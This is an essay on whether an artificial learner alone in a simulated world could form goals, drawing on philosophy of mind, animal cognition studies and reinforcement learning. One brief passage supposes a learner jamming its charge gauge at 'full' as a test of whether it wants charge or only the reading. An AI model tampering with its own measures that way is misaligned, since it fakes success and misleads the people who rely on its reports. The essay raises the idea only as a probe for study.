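# Would an AI deprived of other agents develop goals? The role of social environments in motivation

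## What counts as a goal, and what counts as being alone?

People want many things that they would be unlikely to think of alone, because they copy each other, compete, look for approval and take over projects that others began. It is unclear whether the presence of others makes wanting possible in the first place or only supplies some of the things to want. Humans are poor subjects for settling this question, since they all descend from a long line of social animals. Artificial agents, meaning artificial systems that sense their surroundings and choose actions that affect them, may be better subjects because a programmer can build one that never meets another agent.

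Suppose a learning program is in a simulated world with loose stones and branches, weather that shifts between calm and storms, and a few charging spots, far apart, that run out and refill slowly. Every move uses energy, and storms drain more. The program is the only agent there, so it has no rivals for the charging spots, no parent and no prey. It also has nobody's writings to learn from. Would it come to want anything? If it did, would it keep finding new things to want once it had energy to spare?

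The programmer wants the learner to stay charged and will adjust it until it does, but that doesn't establish what goals the learner itself has, if any. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is whatever people or evolution selected it to do well at, from its own goals, which are the outcomes the system itself works towards. On Ngo's account, insects maintain complex societies only because evolution gave them the right instincts. He suspected that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at professional level, could similarly be very good at winning without understanding what winning was or how their moves led to it. The solitary learner might also stay charged for years through a single reflex, such as turning towards the nearest bright spot, and have no goal at all.

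Ngo grades goal-directedness by six abilities, each of which a system can have to a different degree. Self-awareness means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour changes it. Planning means considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Consequentialism means choosing among those plans by the value of their outcomes, and scale is how sensitive that choice is to effects far away or far in the future. Coherence means being internally unified in pursuing the plan judged best. Flexibility means changing the plan as circumstances change instead of repeating the same pattern. A calculator probably has none of these abilities, a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion has a little consequentialism, and people lose coherence when they are torn between plans. Ngo thinks that these abilities appear only where training selects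 for them, and that competition with other agents might select for them more strongly.

Some theorists of biology apply a stricter standard for what counts as a goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, contrasts a machine, whose goal an outside observer specifies in advance, with a living organisation that generates its own most basic goal, which is to go on existing. By that standard, the solitary learner's goal comes from the programmer rather than from the learner itself. But even a lone bacterium has a goal on this view, so the standard doesn't support the idea that goals require other agents. The standard also concerns where a goal came from rather than how it is pursued. People pursue food with great ingenuity even though their hunger came from evolution.

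### A working test for a goal

A system that pursues an outcome should try another way to reach it when something blocks the first. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card for ever, while Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds a way round or over it. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay lodged under an upturned jar, but a frog in the same spot explores until it finds the rim. James described the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means" and made it his criterion for the presence of mind.

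Later philosophers turned the idea into two conditions, plasticity and persistence, whose definitions Mark Bedau takes from Ernest Nagel in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to some state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from the state. A marble in a bowl meets both conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns after every nudge, but it has no goal. Bedau considers stricter definitions and finds that they also admit systems without goals. One requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies because the band changes length with the temperature. Another requires two independent restoring forces, which a steel pendulum hanging over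 a magnet has. Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without mentioning value. Some animal behaviour is also hard to classify. James reports that a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot and, after losing that foot, will often use the left.

A further condition supplies some of what is missing without a theory of value: the system trades the outcome against others. A marble can't do this because it has nothing to give up. The trade must also depend on what the system has learned about the alternatives. A steel pendulum with a magnet off to one side comes to rest between the two pulls, which is a compromise of a sort, but it can't learn about the alternatives and settle somewhere else as a result. So the working test for a goal is that the system persists past obstacles, switches means when one fails, and accepts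 less of the outcome, or gives up more for it, depending on what else it has found to be available.

A thermostat persists, in that the heater runs longer if someone opens a window in January. But running the heater is its only means of holding the set temperature, since it can never shut the window, and nothing competes with that temperature. It therefore doesn't count as having a goal.

A route planner comes closer to having a goal. If a road is closed, it finds another, and if it is told to avoid tolls, it will choose a longer drive. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal definition that the planner fits. It defines a goal as a set of states to reach plus a condition on when to reach them (for instance "eventually"), and an agent as a function that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The goal is therefore an input. The driver gives the planner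 its destination and tells it how to trade time against money, and the planner does nothing if the driver gives up on the trip. It is a borderline case at best, because it pursues an outcome by a narrow range of means and only for as long as somebody asks it to.

Foraging animals pass this test more clearly, even very small ones. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and have brains that would fit on a pinhead. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider looked out from a tower at two boxes, one containing lures made from dead prey and the other containing bits of leaf. The apparatus stood in a pan of water, which *Portia* avoids, so to reach the prey by a dry route the spider had to climb down the tower and first walk in the wrong direction. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters removed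 the lures so that it could not steer by sight. With no training and only one trial each, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the other.

Bumblebees make trade-offs. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees two feeders of 40% sugar solution and two others that held between 10% and 40%, depending on the group. They then heated the first pair to a noxious 55 °C. When the cool feeders were just as sweet, the hot feeders' share of feeds fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The less sugar the cool feeders held, the more often the bees used the hot ones. The bees chose by colours they had learned rather than by sampling every feeder, so their trade-off relied on memory, unlike the pendulum's compromise. Admittedly, these are different animals in different experiments, and the spiders planned a detour in advance,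 which is not quite the same as switching after a failure, as James's intact frog did.

Some researchers doubt that any test of this kind identifies a fact about the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. Every behaviour fits some goal, so separating meaningful goals from silly ones requires a further criterion, and they consider the choice of criterion arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, using the example of a mouse in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. If there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be that piece, any piece, or an end to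 its hunger.

Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that researchers should model goal-directedness as something that emerges among several interacting agents. This is a proposal about how observers should study goals, and it could be a good one even if lone systems had many goals. Their argument also implies that a lone learner should be easier to interpret, because calculating what either of two mice is aiming at becomes intractable once they are watching each other. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity about the cheese by moving the cheese, blocking the path or offering something else, but probably can't eliminate it. The remaining ambiguity may be tolerable when comparing lone systems with social ones, provided the experimenter holds both to the same standard.

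### Rewards, drives and preferences

The solitary agent learns by reinforcement. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Here the state might be the agent's position, charge and the weather, and the reward might be the charge gained minus the charge spent. The agent adjusts how it chooses actions to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Delaying a reward by ten steps reduces it to about a third of its value when γ is 0.9, but only to about nine-tenths when γ is 0.99. A γ closer to 1 therefore makes it more worthwhile to cross a storm now to reach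 a full charging spot later.

A learner can do well on this sum without having the sum, or its charge, as a goal. Psychologists had the same problem telling whether rats had goals. A drive, such as hunger, is a built-in push towards a kind of behaviour and needs no picture of an outcome. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) describes goals as internal representations of desired states, so on that definition a goal does need one. Clark Hull tried to explain behaviour with drives and habits alone. According to *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), Hull held that when a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food, the drop in hunger strengthens the link between tone and press. Eventually, on his account, the tone sets off the press even in a rat that is barely hungry. His rival Edward Tolman thought that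 rats learn what leads to what and use that knowledge to get where they want to go.

The two theories predict the same behavior from a rat that always enters a cross-shaped maze from the north and finds food in the west arm. Their predictions differ when the experimenter starts the rat from the south. A rat that has learned to turn right will turn right again and end up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned where the food is will go west. Experiments have found both results, depending on factors such as the amount of training and the look of the room.

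Laboratories now rely on two tests of whether an animal is acting towards a goal, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* sets out. In contingency degradation, the experimenter hands out the food whether or not the animal presses the lever. In devaluation, pressing still produces food, but the food has lost its appeal, usually because the animal has just eaten its fill. An animal acting towards a goal presses less in both cases, while one acting out of habit keeps pressing. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had been working for than after the same time with a different flavour.

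For these mice, the food has lost its place in a ranking. A preference is a stored ranking of outcomes that a system can weigh against others and combine with its beliefs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the capacity for preferences as central to goal-directedness. On this account, a chess program prefers winning to losing. It could have had the opposite preference, so something in the program has to keep a lasting record of which one it has.

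A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. If the solitary learner builds a stone wall to shelter from storms, and shelters to save charge, the wall is an instrumental goal. If the storms stop for good and the learner keeps building, it may have acquired a new final goal, or it may be continuing out of habit. Taking away the stones would help to tell which, because a learner that has the wall as a goal should try branches, while one that only has a habit of stacking stones would have nothing to stack.

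### Three claims about company, three grades of isolation

"Goals need company" can mean several things. The strongest version is that an agent needs company to have any goals at all. A weaker version is that a lone agent can have the final goals it starts with, such as staying charged, and the instrumental goals that serve them, but would never acquire new final goals. A still weaker version is that a lone agent might acquire a few new final goals and then stop, so only company can sustain open-ended goals, meaning a continuing supply of new, learnable ones.

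These claims require different evidence to refute. A single lone agent that passes the working test would refute the claim about any goal, and a single lone builder that turns to branches would seriously weaken the claim about new final goals. The claim about open-ended goals is harder to refute. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that keeps producing, over an infinite horizon, things that an observer considers novel, and no experiment lasts that long. Even experiments with autotelic agents (artificial learners that set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them) can show only that the agents have not yet stopped producing novel things. Novelty can also be trivial. A learner that aims for a tower of ten stones, then eleven, then twelve, never runs out of new goals, but few observers would find them interesting.

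Being alone also comes in degrees. Other agents include prey, predators and rivals as well as friends, so the learner's world has none of them. A castaway adult is isolated now, but she arrived with a language, a trade and perhaps a promise to keep. A child raised by no one, if it could survive, would be isolated for life, but would still have a brain that evolved among parents, mates and enemies. The same is true of a *Portia* spider that hatched and grew up alone. Cross and colleagues conclude that its skill at detours is innate, and they suggest that the danger of hunting animals that can also hunt it may have favoured such flexible methods. If so, even a spider that had never met another agent would have inherited part of its skill from ancestors that had. Only a system with no social past, either in its making or in its training data, is isolated in origin.

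No built system can literally meet that last condition, because its builder is an agent. The solitary learner comes close if it starts from random settings, its reward depends only on energy, and it never sees anything a person has written or done. Each further human choice about what to reward moves it further from the condition. For example, if a programmer adds a bonus for stacking stones and the learner then builds a wall, the wall is hardly evidence that the learner found that goal by itself.

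Three claims and three grades of isolation give nine questions, and an answer to one applies to another only in certain directions. If a system isolated in origin forms a goal, then goals as such do not require present, past or ancestral company. A castaway who fills thirty years with new projects is much weaker evidence, because she can do without company now, but all her projects may be variations on things that other people taught her. Failures are harder to generalize from than successes. If the child raised by no one grew up listless, wanting might depend on company, or a human brain might simply break down without care, as it would without food. The second explanation doesn't apply to the solitary learner, which never depended on care. If the learner stopped finding new goals, the cause could be a barren world or a weak learning method, and companions would be only one of the things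 worth adding.

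## What do thought experiments about lifelong solitude show?

It would be unethical to raise a child in complete solitude to find out what it would want, but philosophers have been imagining such cases for more than eight hundred years. Some describe what the solitary mind goes on to want. Others argue that it couldn't think about anything in particular, and so couldn't want anything in particular. An imagined case is poor evidence of what would actually happen, because its author decides what happens. It is better evidence of what an author has to give a solitary creature for it to want anything, and of whether the idea of such a creature having goals makes sense.

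### A boy raised by a doe

In *Hayy Ibn Yaqzân*, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufail (also spelled Ibn Tufayl) tells of a boy, Hayy, who grows up on an island without people. Encyclopedia.com's entry on the tale dates it to between 1169 and 1182. Ibn Tufail gives two accounts of how Hayy got there. In one, a princess who has married in secret puts her newborn son in a small ark, and the tide carries it to the island. In the other, Hayy has no parents. A mass of earth ferments on the island, God sends a spirit into it, and a heart, a brain and a liver form inside.

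The earth-born Hayy is in one sense isolated in origin, because he has no ancestors whose social lives could have shaped him. But Ibn Tufail reports that the two accounts of Hayy's birth agree on everything that happens next, and the earth-born infant cries for food just as the princess's son does. The tale therefore can't show what difference a social ancestry makes, because Ibn Tufail gives the earth-born boy whatever ancestors would have given him.

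Hunger is Hayy's first motive, and attachment soon follows. A doe that has lost her fawn hears him crying and suckles him. She later leads him to fruit trees, cracks hard shells for him and keeps him warm at night. He cries whenever she stays away longer than usual. He also learns to imitate the calls of the deer so well that he can ask for help or tell them to come nearer. By this time he desires some things and dislikes others even when they are absent, so his motives go beyond simple drives like hunger.

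Then he compares himself with the animals. They have fur or feathers, and they fight with horns, hooves or teeth, while he is naked and loses every contest over fruit. The fawns he grew up with have sprouted horns. By the age of seven he has despaired of growing any, and he makes himself a covering of leaves. When the leaves wither, he plaits new ones in layers, and he strips branches to use as weapons. Later he thinks of wearing a dead beast's tail but notices that animals avoid the dead of their own kind. He waits until he finds a dead eagle that no animal avoids, and wears its skin, wings and tail. He switches means when one fails. He also gives things up for an outcome, since he saves the sweetest fruit for the doe when she is old.

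When the doe dies, Hayy searches her ears and eyes for whatever has stopped her. He knows he can't hear when his fingers are in his ears, so he hopes to find and remove a similar obstruction in her. His study of nature begins as this attempt to bring her back. According to New Learning Online's *Ibn Tufayl on Knowledge from Experience and the Discovery of the Creator*, he eventually concludes by reason alone that there must be a Creator.

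Hayy grows up without humans, but he has the company of animals. The doe looks after him, he imitates the herd, and other animals compete with him for fruit. He wants clothes and weapons because he compares himself with the animals, and he becomes interested in anatomy because the doe dies. Without them he would still feel hunger, thirst, and some discomfort from the sun and the night air, which would probably be enough to make him look for food and shelter. Perhaps he would also have become curious about the stars, but the only explanation the tale offers for that is the excellent mind Ibn Tufail gave him. The tale is therefore weak support for the idea that a completely solitary boy would find new final goals. If anything, it suggests that he would not, because Ibn Tufail used another animal whenever he needed a motive for a new project.

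### A statue that smells a rose

In the *Traité des sensations* (*Treatise on the Sensations*, 1754), the French priest and philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a statue that gains one sense at a time. New World Encyclopedia's *Etienne Bonnot de Condillac* describes the statue as having the inner organization of a human being and a soul that has never received an idea.

Condillac started with smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac* explains that a statue smelling a rose would have no idea of a rose, or of itself as separate from the smell. It would experience itself as being the smell. If another smell followed while the statue still remembered the rose, it could learn that it had been something different before, and so that it lasts through time. Some smells would be pleasant and others painful. The statue couldn't move, so its only response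 to a painful smell would be to distract itself with one it remembered or imagined.

The statue learns through touch that there are other things in the world. When it touches its own body, it feels something solid both in its hand and in the part it touches, but when it touches anything else, it feels this only in its hand. The last part of Condillac's book is about an isolated man with all five senses, and begins with how he learns to be selective in satisfying his needs.

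Condillac derived every later motive from pleasure and pain. In the summary by New Advent, a Catholic reference site, a need is the pain of lacking something that nature or habit has made necessary. The need turns the creature's faculties towards the missing thing, and this turning is desire. A desire that has become a dominant habit is a passion, and a desire that hope has made stronger and more lasting is will. Because habit can create needs, a solitary creature could acquire needs it didn't start with. For example, a statue that has grown used to roses might come to need them.

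Readers usually take Condillac to have denied that the mind has any inborn structure. The article *Habits of Mind* argues that this misreads his work from 1754 onwards. On either reading, the statue has some motivation built in, because every sensation it has is pleasant or painful to some degree. Condillac also decided what would please it, much as a programmer chooses what to reward. When the statue has only sight, it sees patches of colour side by side but doesn't notice their shapes, because only the colours please or pain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this a rather large presumption. A statue that enjoyed shapes would have had a reason to trace their edges, and might have developed different interests.

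The *Traité des sensations* also discusses a real child, found in the forests of Lithuania, who was said to show no sign of reason. Condillac thought that the child had reasoned well enough to stay alive but had never had occasion to think about anything else. It lacked the ideas that the statue acquires once it has needs besides food, as well as everything that people learn from each other. The child's case doesn't show how much of this was due to the constant search for food and how much to solitude. But the statue is also alone and still acquires ideas that the child lacked, so Condillac apparently thought that a solitary mind with time to spare could want more than food. If he was right, a robot learning alone that seemed to want only to charge its battery might do so because it was short of power, rather than because it was alone.

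### Could a lone creature's desires be about anything?

Ibn Tufail and Condillac both assume that a solitary creature's desires can be about something. Hayy wants a tail, and the statue wants to smell the rose again. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied this. He compared a solitary creature to a man bolted to the ground, who could see what direction an object was in, but for whom the question of how far away it was would have no meaning. A surveyor finds the distance by sighting the object from two places, and Davidson thought that it similarly takes two creatures to fix what a thought is about. He called this process triangulation.

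Critics usually find two arguments in Davidson's papers, one about what thoughts refer to and one about the idea of error. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends a version of the argument that combines the two.

1. What a simple thought is about depends partly on what normally causes thoughts like it. A thought is about cows partly because cows normally bring it on.
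2. Every response has many causes. When Robinson says "banana", the causes include the banana, the light coming off it and the stimulation of his eyes. This is the distance problem. The banana is also a fruit, a yellow object and something to eat, and his thought could concern any of these. This is the aspect problem.
3. Nothing about a creature that has spent its whole life alone settles either problem. An observer wouldn't merely find it hard to tell what the creature was thinking about. There would be no fact to discover.
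4. A second creature helps with distance if it reacts to the same thing and also to the first creature's reactions. The stimulation of Robinson's eyes doesn't cause Friday's response, but the banana causes both men's responses.
5. To settle the aspect, the creature must itself class some causes as similar, and it must be possible for it to do so wrongly. It therefore needs the idea that things can be different from how they seem.
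6. Only conversation can give it that idea. Two speakers can disagree about what they see and settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on the mere word of either. A solitary creature always has the only say.
7. A creature that has never talked with anyone therefore has no thoughts.

The conclusion extends to desires. As Montminy (2003) points out in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Davidson held that a creature without beliefs can't have any propositional attitudes, such as wanting the rain to stop. If so, a creature that had always been alone might move towards bananas, but it couldn't want one.

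Davidson's argument concerns lifelong isolation, so a castaway could still think. Defoe's Crusoe, for example, had talked with people for years before his shipwreck. Davidson also imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact copy of him. He denied that this "Swampman" would have any thoughts, even though it would behave just as he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Davidson, the copy would lack the causal history that connects a thinker with other people and the world.

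### Does a second creature help?

Kirk Ludwig disputes the fourth step. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) describes two people watching the news who exclaim at the same moment. The screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal, the broadcast from the studio and the distant events in the report, so the two causal chains meet at more than one point. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig 2020) adds that picking the nearest common cause doesn't help, because that would be the light just in front of the screen, and the viewers aren't thinking about light.

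Ludwig argues that people work out what others are talking about by relying on what they themselves find noticeable and assuming that others notice the same things. But this explanation uses facts about the interpreter's own mind, and Davidson wanted to explain how thoughts get their content without presupposing any such facts. An interpreter who is allowed to use them could also use them to interpret a solitary creature.

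Montminy considers a harder version of the distance problem. An interpreter could take Robinson's word "banana" to refer to stimulations that come from bananas, and reinterpret the rest of his language to match, so that "ripe" means "coming from something ripe". Every sentence would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Friday's arrival wouldn't rule out this reading, because the interpreter could treat Friday's words the same way, and Robinson's talk of a "common cause" as well. Montminy concludes that nobody can solve the problem. But people evidently have thoughts, so being unable to solve it can't prevent a solitary creature from having them. Davidson accepted that nothing settles whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, and he didn't infer that nobody thinks.

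The example of undetached parts comes from W. V. Quine, whose views on reference Davidson largely shared. Montminy uses bananas for the same purpose and asks why this kind of uncertainty should be harmless when uncertainty about distance is fatal.

Ludwig also compares the solitary case with the social one. A physical duplicate of an ordinary person, Robin, forms by chance on an empty island. She appears to build a shelter, to look for blackberries and to be disappointed when a bush she remembers is bare. On another island, a duplicate Robin meets a duplicate Friday. She thinks they have picked from a certain bush before, because it stands by a rock shaped like a duck's head. He thinks it is a different bush, because the earlier one stood by a rock that looked like a rabbit. The question is whether anything in the pair's behaviour gives them thoughts if Robin alone has none.

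Ludwig argues that if what Robin does in solitude doesn't settle what she thinks, meeting Friday won't settle it either. Suppose some bizarre interpretation fits everything she does alone. A matching one should fit everything Friday does before they meet. When they do meet, the two bizarre interpretations should fit together just as well as the two ordinary ones, so the pair's behaviour would still leave their thoughts unsettled.

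Verheggen replies that Ludwig is watching the islanders from outside, as if their movements were enough to show what they mean. Verheggen asks how Robin, from her own point of view, could get the idea of being wrong. Suppose Robin finds the bush bare. She might conclude that an animal has eaten the berries or that she took a wrong turn, and whichever she chooses will be correct as far as she is concerned. If Friday is there, her choice alone can't settle which explanation is correct.

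This moves most of the weight of the argument to the sixth step, where I find the solitary creature's defenders more convincing.

Ludwig suggests that wrong decisions have consequences. If Robin decides that an empty bush still has berries and relies on it for supper, she goes hungry despite her decision. And if Robin and Friday must already have thoughts to disagree, it seems fair to allow that Robin, when alone, can have thoughts that new evidence contradicts.

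Other examples show how this could happen. In Ludwig's earlier paper, someone thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside, then walks closer and finds a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so he must give up one of the two beliefs. Montminy describes three more ways in which a lifelong Robinson could discover error. A stick half under water looks bent from one angle and straight from another. A stone bounces off a frozen pond, although every earlier stone sank. A distant horse seems to have three legs, and Robinson can imagine seeing a fourth from somewhere else. Verheggen could rightly answer that Robinson still decides for himself which belief to drop, but two people who settle a dispute can also settle it wrongly.

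Montminy's other objection is that Davidson's reasons support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. They may show that a thinker must be able to triangulate with somebody, but not that it must already have done so. Robinson might say "banana" just before he meets Friday, and again in the same circumstances afterwards. Davidson doesn't claim that the meeting teaches Robinson to attend to bananas instead of stimulations. The only relevant difference is in Robinson's history, and Montminy sees no reason why this should give the second remark a subject that the first one lacked. He compares thought with colour. A surface can be red without anybody having looked at it, even though being red may depend on how normal observers would judge it. Ludwig ends up with a similar fallback for Davidson, in which the ability to communicate is enough.

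### Crusoe and the rule for "plus"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument for a related conclusion, based on a puzzle about arithmetic. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, but he didn't fully endorse it or insist that Wittgenstein would have put it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the puzzle. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The quus of x and y is x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus and should now answer 125 rather than 5.

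Her past answers can't settle what she meant, and any instruction she gave herself could also be interpreted in a deviant way. Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that wouldn't settle it, because her dispositions are finite while addition covers infinitely many cases, and she is also disposed to make mistakes. Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, identifies three requirements for an adequate account: it must cover new cases, explain why her answer is justified by what she meant, and allow for her to get things wrong.

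Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means plus by "plus". He argues instead that other people are entitled to say she means plus when her responses agree with theirs often enough. A Crusoe isolated from birth has nobody to agree or disagree with. If he confidently calls a blue shell "green", nothing counts against him. Wittgenstein's point is that when "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", there is no such thing as being right.

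Kripke did allow that people could describe a physically isolated Crusoe as following rules, provided they applied their own community's standards to him. But he denied that facts about Crusoe alone could make the description correct. So on his view, a visitor watching from a boat might be entitled to say that Crusoe was counting, even if the two had never met.

In 1954, A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated whether there could be a private language. Ayer thought a Robinson Crusoe, alone since infancy, could invent names for the plants and animals on his island. Crusoe would have no one to check his usage, but Ayer pointed out that checking with other people also depends on recognizing what they say, so every check ends in an act of recognition that nobody checks further. Rhees replied that making the same sound regularly isn't the same as following a rule, and that a word can be misused only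 where there is a shared way of using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that some of Wittgenstein's defenders fell back on claiming that Ayer's kind of Crusoe was impossible, a claim it considers not very plausible.

The same entry argues that Wittgenstein was instead attacking a language for inner sensations that only its inventor could possibly understand. Crusoe's names for plants are different because a visitor could learn them. He also lives in a world independent of his impressions, so his memories of events can be right or wrong.

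Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker defended solitary rule-following in 1984. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought a practice requires regular action on many occasions, but not necessarily by many agents. On their view, a Crusoe who cut a notch for every new moon, and went back to add one he had missed, could be following a rule. The correction shows more than regularity, so it also answers part of Rhees's point. Norman Malcolm disagreed, holding that Wittgenstein considered language essentially social. John Canfield thought both views could be right, since a person can play chess alone even though it is essentially a game for two.

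Simon Blackburn doubted that a community helps. Its members have given only finitely many answers and have only finite dispositions, so everything they have said about sums also fits some deviant rule. Kripke's Wittgenstein can respond that agreement was never meant to supply the missing fact. But then Crusoe is no different from anyone else in lacking it. Azzouni accepts most of Kripke's case against dispositions but argues for a solution that doesn't favour the community. He suspects that social solutions look unavoidable partly because Kripke's discussion mostly leaves out what people use numbers for. His example is someone counting objects, such as the oranges in a basket.

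### What the arguments would rule out

If all these replies fail and Davidson was right, bumblebees have no beliefs or desires, because they don't talk. They nevertheless weigh painful heat against sweeter food. Davidson's argument applies equally to a bee with hundreds of companions and a bee raised alone. It separates speakers from everything else, so it puts most social animals in the same group as solitary ones.

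According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Davidson, he allowed that animals without language may have a mental life and that mental concepts can be useful in explaining what they do. The working test for a goal requires no more than that, and a system can pass it without having the concept of truth.

For goals in this sense, the distance problem is whether the solitary learner wants charge or only a high reading on its gauge. An experimenter could test this by letting it jam the gauge at "full" and seeing whether it stopped visiting the charging spots. In either case it might still be pursuing some outcome, and a second learner beside it wouldn't make the result any clearer.

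Preferences guide action only together with beliefs, so if belief requires the concept of objective truth, a lone learner has no preferences in the full sense. Montminy discusses a less demanding condition for belief, that a creature be disposed to adjust its representations appropriately when it meets new evidence. A learner that stops going to a charging spot after finding it empty several times could meet this condition. So could Condillac's statue once it can move, with or without the inborn structure that the article *Habits of Mind* attributes to his philosophy.

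Davidson's argument does apply to goals that a creature holds as judgements, which can be right or wrong. Wanting to be fair, to prove a theorem or to do something worthwhile seems to involve such judgements. If a creature that had always been alone couldn't make them, it would miss much of what people live for, which would give some support to the claim that new final goals need company. On Montminy's weaker version, though, a solitary creature could have such goals if it was able to join a conversation. A simple learning program couldn't, but that would be because it lacks linguistic ability, which a companion might or might not give it.

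How a solitary creature would acquire that ability is a separate question. In Ludwig's example, Robin gets it by a fluke. Montminy supposes that his Robinson speaks something that sounds like English, and admits that readers may find this implausible. Their replies show at most that a creature could logically have thoughts without past company. In practice, it might still need company to acquire them, as people usually need a teacher to learn to read.

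Wittgenstein's worry that whatever seems right will count as right also applies to a learner that sets its own goals and decides when it has reached them. If it builds a wall to keep off the wind, it can check whether the wall blocks the wind. But if its goal is a beautiful wall, it could call any heap of stones beautiful and move on. Another agent might object, which would give the learner a reason to try again if it cared about the objection.

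## What could give a solitary learner any goals at all?

The case for solitary goals starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is bread in the kitchen will go there only if she also wants to eat, or wants something else that going there would bring. If Hume is right, a learner can't have goals until something makes some outcomes count for more than others. The question is whether only other agents can provide this.

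In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses Hume's view to support the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. If Hume was right, a very intelligent system could discover what is worth doing and still not want to do it, because the discovery would be just another belief. Bostrom suggests that an alien from a social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about either. Its only goal could be one that doesn't involve other agents, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

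The thesis is about which agents could exist and doesn't explain how one of them would get its goal. It also doesn't depend entirely on Hume being right. Bostrom points out that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. If Hume was wrong, beliefs would probably give the solitary learner an extra source of goals, unless only a social creature could form the beliefs in question. Davidson thought this was true of all beliefs.

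A program that only predicts might watch the world of stones and storms and forecast where the next storm will go. Its forecasts change nothing, and no weather is better for it than any other. On Hume's view, this program has no desires, and companions wouldn't give it any. It would only gain more beliefs, about what they would do and perhaps about their disapproval of it.

Training does evaluate the program by correcting its wrong forecasts, but the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* why this kind of correction isn't enough to give it goals. His example is AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs. After each photograph, AlexNet receives the correct label and adjusts itself, but its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. It therefore can't learn to act now to bring about something later. A program that learns to play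 Atari games from the score can learn this, because each move changes what it will face next. Butlin counts the game-playing program as an agent and AlexNet as only a classifier.

The ability to affect the world doesn't supply a motive either. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) points out that a formal account of agency, which measures how much an agent controls its surroundings and how much they influence it, gives the agent no reason to do one thing rather than another. Shenhav proposes that people act because they expect to feel better or to avoid feeling worse. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions whether describing the world and evaluating it are separate to begin with, and suggests that both emerge together from an agent's goal. But that proposal still needs a goal to start from.

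### From one reward to a chain of goals

A single rewarding outcome can make many other things worth pursuing. Suppose food is behind a locked door and the key is on the floor, one move from the door. Eating brings a reward of 100, nothing else brings any reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a situation is the discounted sum of rewards the learner can expect from then on, which Rothkopf and Ballard write as V(s) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. If the learner always makes the best move, the values are as follows.

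| Situation | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At the open door | Eat | 100 |
| At the locked door with the key | Unlock the door | 90 |
| One move from the door, holding the key | Walk to the door | 81 |
| Beside the key | Pick it up | 72.9 |
| At the locked door without the key | Walk to the key | 65.6 |

A learner at the locked door without the key is right next to the food, but this position has the lowest value in the table. It does better to walk away from the food first, much as the *Portia* spiders did with their prey. Picking up the key raises the value from 72.9 to 81, although nobody has ever rewarded the learner for holding a key.

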